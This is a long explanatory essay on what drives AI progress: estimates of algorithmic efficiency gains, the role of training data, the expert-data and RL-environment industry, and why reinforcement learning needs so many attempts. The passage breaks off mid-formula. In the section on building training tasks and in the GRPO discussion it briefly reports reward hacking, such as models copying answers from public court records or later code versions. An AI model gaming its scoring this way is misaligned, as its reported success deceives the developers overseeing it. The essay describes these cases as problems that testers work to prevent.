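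The estimated halving time is very uncertain. The first version of the paper gave a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. In the published version, Ho and colleagues gave a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. The compute needed falls 64-fold a year if the halving time is 2 months, and about 1.5-fold if it is 22 months.

The central estimate, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. But Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. Their method also can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text, and they assume that an improvement helps small and large models equally.

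### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The transformer architecture dates from 2017 and is used in nearly all current language models. They swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

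Most of the differences were small. A newer activation function, the simple formula applied to each number inside the network, saved a factor of 1.17. A newer way of marking each token's position saved a factor of 1.44. Moving the steps that keep the network's internal numbers in a manageable range saved a factor of 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

The savings also overlapped. If you multiply the separate results for four components, a model with the old versions of all four should need 3.43 times as much compute. When the researchers built that model, it needed only 1.33 times as much. An old component may perform worse in a modern design than in the design it was made for, so testing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

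Going all the way back to an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer, reduced efficiency by a factor of 7.9. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token. The researchers then added estimates from other work: 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token (mixture of experts), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The four factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

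### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

Much of the missing factor may come from the exponents, since the curves for LSTMs and transformers are not parallel. The first version of the paper, as quoted by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the transformer's advantage as 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about the size of the largest training runs in 2023 according to the trend they used.

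| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All of these together | about 3,360 |
| Remainder of the 22,000 | 6.5 |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the explained gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, a developer who could afford only small models saw perhaps a 20-fold improvement over a decade, while the largest developers saw a several-thousand-fold improvement.

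The figure of 352 is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so a slight error in either slope would change it a great deal. The paper's abstract still gives an earlier total of 6,930, twice the revised total. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. Earlier studies disagree about whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale. One on speech found a steeper curve for transformers, while one on translation found little difference between architectures. The advantage probably does grow, but nobody has measured how large it is at the scale of commercial models.

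Scale-dependence also makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size, so simply training larger transformers looks like algorithmic progress when LSTMs are the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger transformers with identical algorithms would seem to gain 63% a year against LSTMs, but nothing against an ordinary transformer. A claim that algorithms improve threefold a year therefore means little without a stated baseline.

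The paper's experiments could not have shown that the remaining factor of 6.5 came from data, and Fogelson, one of its authors, has said that the team does not claim it did. The experiments compared models by loss, which is a poor way to compare datasets because a model trained on encyclopaedia articles will predict encyclopaedia articles well regardless of what else it can do.

### Crossing yearly recipes with yearly datasets

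To compare datasets, researchers have to test what models trained on them can do. An experiment from September 2026, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in their revised paper, did this using a published training recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2. The first collection was OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The last was UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered selection from the whole web.

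They trained models on combinations of recipe and text at five compute budgets, from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They gave every model the same tokenizer and input length, and tested it on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. To measure the gains, they took the score that the 2019 version reached with a given amount of compute and found the smallest budget at which a later version reached it.

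| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better text, same recipe | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipe, same text | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

Better text therefore saved 3.24 times as much compute as better recipes did. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent. In a test of seven recipes on each of seven datasets at 3.16 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise, since each combination was trained only once.

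However, the savings in compute do not multiply. If they did, upgrading both would have given a gain of about 44-fold, but the measured rate, a factor of 1.57 a year, compounds to only about 15-fold. Either the two gains overlap after all, or scores on these tests do not rise steadily with the logarithm of compute.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the experimenters changed one factor at a time, but it is unclear how far it applies to commercial models. Training Chinchilla took almost 60,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the experiment, and the experimenters expect careful selection to matter less for larger models. Bad text takes up some of a small network's limited capacity, but a large network may be able to train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text dozens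 of times.

How collections rank also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, gave worse results than the 2019 collection. Its variety helped little on multiple-choice questions in ordinary web prose, but it might well have done better than the 2019 collection on a test of legal or medical knowledge.

Small runs also miss much of what the recipes were designed to do. As models grew, their training became unstable, ran out of memory or became very slow, and much algorithmic work went into preventing these problems. A change that stops an enormous run from failing halfway has almost no benefit in a run too small to fail. The experimenters consider such changes the main contribution of the newer recipes, but their method could not measure that contribution.

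They also left out synthetic text and expert-written material. Most of their datasets are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much better selection from a fixed set of pages can help.

Larger studies also show that the choice of training text matters, but they don't yield a single figure for how much. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations in which researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, although most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of web text. Filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting changed the exponents of the scaling law as well as its other constants.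 The ranking of the datasets also changed with scale, and the best one for a fixed amount of compute was not always the best for a fixed amount of text. The advantage of good data therefore depends on scale, as the advantage of the transformer seems to, so the 12-fold figure is not a reliable estimate for a model of commercial size.

### What happened in commercial models

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, later reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. Published estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their error ranges. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives fourfold or fivefold, depending on which family of models serves as the baseline.

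If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that architecture explains this, since the two models are not that different, and suggests better data and scale-dependent algorithms as the likely explanations. Models had kept improving over the previous year even though training compute had hardly grown. This favours data, because an algorithm that needs more compute to show its benefits can't explain that improvement.

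Ho's case for the role of data relies mainly on an argument from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen to resemble the tasks they want their models to do, and they spend billions of dollars on it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. It was trained on more text, and that text was much closer to the mathematics, code and factual questions on which people compare models. The argument is based on experience in the field and includes no measurements. If it is right, benchmark scores may overstate the improvement, because a model trained on random web pages may still be better at things nobody tests, such as recalling old forum posts.

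Steven Byrnes arrives at a modest figure for algorithms in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), while stressing that he is no expert on training language models. He credits changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, leaving aside the transformer itself, with a gain of perhaps 10. Four other kinds of progress get separate entries in his accounts:

- methods that let models handle much longer inputs, which he considers important but can't put a number on
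- engineering that gets more out of particular chips, which has a ceiling because no chip can be more than fully used
- better data, including text written by stronger models
- changes such as training models to reason at length, which add abilities and don't fit a measure of efficiency.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that this reduction combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that his account is possible.

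His warning about double counting applies more widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its programs now keep them only 40% busy instead of 60%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%, which is a real 1.5-fold improvement. But counting the new chips as growth in compute already assumes that they are as busy as the old ones, so adding the improvement to algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice.

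In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release date and developer. They expressed the score as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, and a release in the last period instead of the first raised them by 0.69. The progress shared by all developers over that time therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>, or about 7.5.

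Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers' models, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times more efficient. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times more efficient than those near the bottom, after adjusting for release dates.

Yet compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the very best models. The top model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much compute as the top model of the first, Llama 2, and this increase alone was enough to account for the whole rise in the top score. Technique mattered most for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company-specific technique contributed about equally to that drop.

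Outsiders estimated some of the compute figures for secret commercial models, though leaving out these estimates did not change the pattern. The study also excludes models trained to reason at length, which have driven much of the progress since. It can't separate the effects of data and algorithms, because a company's private technique may be a clever training method, a better dataset or a stronger model to learn from.

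### Does synthetic data count as data?

Part of the disagreement is about how to count synthetic text, especially in distillation, where a model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, for 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold saving if only DistilBERT's own training is counted. But a developer starting from nothing would have to train BERT first, and would use 103% of the original compute in total. Distillation saves the developer compute only when many small models share one teacher, or when someone else has already trained the teacher.

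Published estimates usually count only the student model's compute, so distillation appears as a large improvement in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason. Distillation also doesn't help whoever is training the world's most capable model, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

We can classify the gain by where the information in the new text comes from. A distilled student uses its teacher's data and compute. In Yang's bootstrapped pretraining, the new text derives only from the original documents, so it makes more sense to count the gain as a better algorithm that uses extra compute.

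Reinforcement learning is harder to classify as data or algorithm. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, calls it a kind of synthetic data generation, because the model makes many attempts and then learns from the ones that a checking program accepts. By that description, nearly all the recent progress in reasoning is progress in data. But the model writes those attempts itself, and the information it gets from outside is mainly whether each one passed. People supply the tasks and the checker, which is a contribution of data, while the method for learning from the results is an algorithm. The model needed both to improve, so there is no correct way to divide the credit.

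Filtering raises the same problem. The 2025 dataset in the yearly experiment was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model, and one could fairly call that classifier an algorithm. The split of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore compares work on the text with work on the network. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from facts or examples that earlier models had never seen.

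### Does fast catching-up show that data drives progress?

Patel also sees evidence for data in how quickly competitors catch up. He cites an Epoch AI finding that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He points out that a rival can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't extract the settings and architectural tricks used to build it. If those tricks were driving progress, he argues, followers should find it harder to keep up.

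Rivals catch up quickly, and Aaron Scher estimated how quickly in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). For each level of capability, he tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach it and fitted a line through the successive records. Between 2023 and 2025, the requirement fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so neither average is precise. Critics also noted that newer models may be trained more specifically for the tests, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

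But Scher stresses that catching up differs from advancing the frontier. Followers can learn from the leader's outputs, which fits Patel's account. They also know the goal is reachable, and they can often read how others reached it. Nobody can extract a training trick by questioning a chatbot, but developers publish many of their tricks, and a competent team can rediscover others once it knows they exist. We would therefore expect followers to catch up quickly whether progress came from data and copying were easy, or progress came from algorithms that spread within a few months.

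Telling these apart would require studying followers that did not copy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closest, since it excludes models known to be distilled and still finds a fourfold or fivefold gain each year. Some undisclosed copying may remain in its data, but the result suggests that followers would improve quickly even without a leader's answers to train on. It does not show whether better text or better algorithms would be responsible.

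## What do human experts and engineers contribute?

AI companies now supplement text from the web by paying lawyers, doctors and programmers to write training material, and engineers to build simulated workplaces where models can practise. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel mentions job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings.

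### Teaching a model to draft a legal filing

Suppose a developer wants a model to draft a fairly simple legal document. When someone sues a company in a US federal court, the company usually has to file an "answer", which admits or denies each numbered claim and lists the company's defences. If the company leaves out a defence, such as that the lawsuit was filed too late, it may lose the right to use that defence.

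Staff at the AI company first decide whether the skill is worth training. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI around the start of 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. One founder said laboratories look for work that is valuable and easy to measure, so they may neglect valuable work that is hard to score. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds similar gaps in public tests of AI agents. The 29 tests it includes cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American occupations. They cover five of the seven legal occupations but only nine of the 62 in education. Private training tasks may cover more. Mercor also sells tests, so it benefits from pointing out gaps.

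The developer next needs lawyers, and often gets them through a firm like Mercor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts than to find them, partly because contractors may hand in text written by a language model. Confidentiality is another problem, because a litigator's most useful examples are real cases. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that the firm tells contractors not to upload a former employer's documents, but acknowledged that it might sometimes happen. Dina also reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach in spring 2026.

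The lawyers write example answers and marking guides, called rubrics. A rubric might give one point for responding to every numbered claim and five for noticing that the claim came too late. It might also deduct points for citing a case that doesn't exist. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* describes engineers using rubrics to grade a model's responses and flag its failures. Developers rely more on examples when experts can easily produce good work but nobody can score it reliably. A rubric can miss what makes work good. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task pass the automatic tests, though some are much better designed than others.

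Engineers then build the RL environment, the software in which the model works and is scored. For the legal task, it might contain the complaint, a folder of emails and contracts, a word processor and a legal search tool. The grader is often another language model that applies the lawyers' rubric. Start-ups, expert-data firms, software companies and the laboratories' own staff build these environments. Barber and Denain report prices of around $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Each task costs another $200 to $2,000, and exclusive use costs four or five times as much as shared use. Many cheap copies are useless, and one researcher complained of buggy websites quickly generated with AI.

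Before training, testers look for ways a model could earn a high score without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. If the task uses a real lawsuit, for example, the company's actual answer may be in the public court record, and a model with web access could copy it. In programming tasks, models have found the solution by looking at later versions of the code. Interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality and said it takes many rounds of checking. Testers also adjust the difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at the start. If it never succeeds, a second expert can attempt the task without seeing the solution, to check that it is possible.

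The laboratory's researchers then run the training, which can cost more than the task did. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and produces 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $480, or $2,400 if the task is used in five training runs. They projected attempt lengths from a trend and used the price customers paid for a commercial model, which may be well above the cost of running it. They also sell environments, so they gain if laboratories pay more for them. But even if the true cost is half their estimate, a laboratory that saves a few hundred dollars on a bad task can waste more than that on training.

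Finally, someone has to test whether the model can do the job. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) does this for tax work, using 50 environments with 1,789 files. In one task, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that on either date she would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the rule if the sale was delayed beyond the end of August 2027. A grader that checked only the answer to her question would have missed this omission. Tests can also make a model look better than it is if they closely resemble its training tasks, which is a risk when the same firms sell both.

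### How large is the industry?

Mercor is probably the largest of the three best-known expert-data firms. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Sacra, which analyses private companies, estimates that by the end of October 2026 Mercor was taking in $3 billion a year. These revenue figures include the money Mercor pays its experts.

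*Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) reports that Surge AI's 2025 revenue was $1.4 billion, though no company document confirms this. Scale AI told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million in 2024. It also reports more than $1 billion in new business for 2025 (Scale AI, 2026). Scale's revenue and new business both include AI applications it builds for companies and governments, and its chief executive has moved investment away from data labelling.

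Published counts of experts vary because firms count different things. Sacra estimates that Surge has about 50,000 expert contractors and 130 full-time employees. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* (2025) gives Mercor more than 30,000 experts, while Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims more than five million in its network. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to a Chinese account of its financial documents by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. That would be about $410 million for the first half of 2026. Split among 30,000 people, it would come to nearly $14,000 each. Split among five million, it would be roughly $80 each, so most of them can have done very little paid work.

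Laboratories still spend far more on compute than on experts and environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. The laboratories' revenue is larger still. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year. Even if all of Mercor's revenue came from those two companies, its October rate would be less than 3% of theirs.

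### When does expensive training pay?

Patel accepts that training a model this way is extremely wasteful compared with teaching a person, but he argues that laboratories can afford it because they can spread the cost over billions of sessions. The illustrative calculation below uses the legal answer to check this argument. The prices for tasks, environments and compute come from the sources above, and everything else is an assumption.

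The developer buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and one good environment for $300,000. Training compute costs $2,400 per task, or $2.4 million in all. Example answers, quality checks and testing cost another $1.3 million, bringing the total to $5 million. The alternative is to spend $50,000 training one junior lawyer, who then drafts 2,000 answers over a career.

| | Model | Junior lawyer |
|---|---|---|
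| Cost of training | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Answers drafted | 20 million | 2,000 |
| Training cost per answer | $0.25 | $25 |
| Cost of drafting each answer | $7.50 for compute and $50 for a lawyer's check | $200 for the lawyer's time |
| Total per answer | $57.75 | $225 |

The model costs 100 times as much to train, but training adds only 25 cents to the cost of each answer. If training were ten times less efficient and cost $50 million, the total cost per answer would rise by only 4%, to $60. For a skill used this often, a developer would save more by reducing the time a lawyer spends checking each draft.

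The training pays for itself once the number of answers, n, satisfies

n > F ÷ (c<sub>person</sub> − c<sub>model</sub>),

where F is the cost of training the model, c<sub>person</sub> is the full cost of a person's draft and c<sub>model</sub> is the cost of the model's draft without its training. Here that is $5 million ÷ ($225 − $57.50), or about 30,000 answers.

For some legal work, a model would never reach that number. If lawyers draft a rare filing only 500 times a year, ten years of use would still leave a training cost of $1,000 per filing. A single firm that wants 400 answers a year in its house style would need 75 years to break even. A model for a filing that lawyers draft 20,000 times a year would break even in 18 months. But if the rules changed every year, the junior lawyer could read the new ones, while the model would never break even if each change required the full $5 million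 again.

Developers can handle such tasks more cheaply by putting the new rules or the house style in the model's input, or by training it only on what has changed. Foody, whose company Mercor sells this service, argues that companies can train a capable open model on their own work for a fraction of what the leading laboratories spend. If training the model cost $50,000, the same as training the junior lawyer, the break-even point would fall to about 300 answers. More efficient learning would therefore make little difference to the cost of common tasks, but it would make many rare, local and fast-changing tasks affordable to automate.

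Some jobs involve more of this second kind of work than others. Patel thinks that even software engineers regularly face problems very different from anything an AI developer could train a model for in advance, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is today.

### Does one trained skill help with others?

The calculation assumes that $5 million buys only one skill. If training on legal answers also made the model better at contracts or tax advice, the cost could be spread over all those skills.

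Some skills probably carry over from one task to another. Being able to find the right date in a folder of emails is useful in many kinds of office work, unlike knowing one court's deadlines. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned a real rule from much less data than they needed for a made-up one, which suggests that earlier training helps most when the new task shares its structure.

For professional skills, the public evidence on how well training carries over is mostly people's impressions. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than other kinds of task do. A researcher wanted related tasks that draw on shared skills. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho says that models generalise to some extent but doesn't give a figure.

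To measure properly whether training on legal answers helps a model with other work, researchers would train one copy of the model on those answers, leave another copy without that training, and compare the two on contracts, tax letters and other tasks that neither had practised. A higher score on new legal answers would show only that the trained copy had learned the skill it was trained on.

Laboratories' purchases are weak, indirect evidence that training in mathematics and programming was not enough to make models good at office work. Barber and Denain identify environments for spreadsheets, expense reports and customer records as a major area of growth, and laboratories would have had less reason to buy these if the earlier training had been enough. But laboratories might also buy them to make an already fairly good model more reliable.

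### How much of this work do models already do?

Models already do some of the work at almost every stage. They grade attempts against rubrics and write code for the simulated software, and some contractors use them to write material that is supposed to come from people. Developers also turn a model's successful attempts into example answers for later training. In that case, people still supply the task and the standard for judging attempts, but they no longer write the answers.

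Programs can generate tasks too. Erdil and colleagues argue that such tasks are cheaper but less varied and less informative. They expected laboratories to move towards tasks that full-time specialists spend months developing, and expected these to cost a few thousand dollars each by about August 2026. Most prices were still between $200 and $2,000 when Barber and Denain did their interviews around the start of that year.

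Good measurements of how much work has passed from experts to models are hard to find. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. That doesn't show how much of the experts' work models have taken over, because Mercor's experts are mostly contractors, who receive about two-thirds of its revenue and aren't counted in employees' salaries.

The growth in payments to experts is more informative. The Information's figures imply that Mercor's revenue in 2025 was about $360 million. According to 茄子, its gross margin that year was about 27%, so it paid contractors at most about $260 million. In the first half of 2026 it paid them about $410 million, so the annual rate had at least tripled. Some of this growth may have come at the expense of other firms, and the experts may be doing different work. But AI tools have not reduced the total that customers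 spend on human expertise, at least at Mercor.

### The bitter lesson

All this paid expertise seems to conflict with a well-known argument by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. As computing power grew, programs that relied on general methods of search and learning eventually outperformed these programs.

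*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a strong reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a weaker one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Rogers replies that language models also depend on human knowledge, which they get from their data. Sutton had acknowledged part of this in a 2025 interview, where he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

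Sutton is right about the learning method. The algorithm that trains a model to draft legal answers contains no rules about law, and the same algorithm can train it to prepare tax returns. Experts had to write such rules by hand for older language programs, which learned systems have largely replaced.

Rogers is right that some legal knowledge has to come from a lawyer or a document. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and use the rules to determine who won each one, so it needs only compute to gain experience. But a model can't learn from self-play how a court changed its rules last week or what a particular client would accept.

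However, a model can find and learn from a correct solution that no person has written, because a program can run new code or check a new proof. The cellular automata that Lee and colleagues used contained no human text, yet they helped models learn language. Rogers therefore goes too far in saying that synthetic data can improve only the form of what a model writes, and that the content must always come from people. Models depend most on experts where no program can check the result, as in much legal work.

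Sutton's argument would apply to the expert-data industry if models with more compute could learn each new skill from fewer examples and rubrics. Erdil and colleagues expect spending on this data to rise instead, because a laboratory that uses more compute on each task wastes more when the task is bad. To settle the question, laboratories would have to publish how many hours of expert work each new skill takes and how that number changes from one model to the next. Total payments to experts wouldn't be enough, since they could rise even while each skill needed less help, if laboratories were adding skills quickly enough.

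## Why does trial and error take machines so many attempts?

Once engineers have built a task and a way to score it, a language model practises by attempting the task repeatedly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, on problems whose answers a program could check. The model made about 5.3 million attempts, and its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It needed so many attempts largely because each one gives very little information about what to change in the model.

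### One question, eight attempts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, training goes through four steps.

1. The model writes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
2. A program scores each rollout, for example with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
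3. The program compares each score r<sub>i</sub> with the group's average. The result is the rollout's advantage, A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. The size of the push depends on the advantage. A cap limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

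Suppose two of the eight rollouts in a group succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout is sound for 3,000 tokens and goes wrong in the last line, training makes the sound steps less likely along with the mistake. It takes many rollouts for these misplaced penalties to average out, which they do because sound steps turn up more often in successes than in failures.

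If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. As a model improves, more of its groups consist entirely of successes, so a larger share of the work is wasted. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, generated extra groups and kept only those with mixed results until each batch was full. Adding this step to the paper's other improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 42% to 50%.

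Scoring each step of a rollout would give more information about where it went wrong. DeepSeek tried this in its 2024 work, using a second neural network to score the steps. For R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek went back to fixed rules because long training against a neural scorer tends to lead to reward hacking.

### How much information is in a pass or a fail?

Patel works out the information in a score in a 2025 essay, *bits per sample*. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average at most

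H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.5 this is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.001 it is 0.011 bits, because the learner could already have guessed that the attempt would fail. Being shown the right answer carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, which increases as the answer becomes more surprising. The table compares the two, and adds how often a group of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures.

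| Success rate p | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 5.6 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 | 0.8% |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, the learner would need nearly 900 scored attempts to get as much information as it would from seeing the answer once.

These figures treat the answer as a single choice. A worked answer has hundreds of tokens, and a model learning to predict it gets a correction at every one. In an essay for Oxford Martin AIGI, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much more information per token prediction provides than reinforcement learning. Each token provides about 3 bits to a model that is well into pretraining, so a 500-token worked answer would provide about 1,500.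 A 10,000-token rollout ends in a single pass or fail, which provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is over a millionfold. Rollouts also take more computing time per token, because a model has to write them one token at a time but can process existing text in parallel.

By this measure, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct. That is about 0.67 megabytes, roughly the size of a novel in plain text.

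### Why a few bits can go a long way

Ord stresses that these are limits on the information available, which may differ greatly from how much a model learns or how useful that learning is. Much of what a model learns from web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use. But a score for solving a problem is about exactly what the developer wants.

Beren Millidge develops this into a reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning often brings strong gains within ten training steps, which pretraining practically never does. Millidge's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that nearly all the information in pretraining is about things other than the task, and acts as noise when the goal is to succeed at that task. As evidence, he points out that a model improves less from learning to predict its own successful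 rollouts than from reinforcement learning, even though prediction gives it a correction at every token. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because training only on successes also discards any useful information in the failures.

Measurements also suggest that bits per token are a poor guide to usefulness. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula for how the reward depends on model size, pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best split gave reinforcement learning about 20% of the compute for a model with 50 million parameters, and about 28% for one with 680 million. If each operation in reinforcement learning were thousands of times less useful than one in pretraining, the best share would be close to zero. But these models are very small, and the reward measures only the kind of task they practised.

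The most extensive measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that the success rate R on new questions of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

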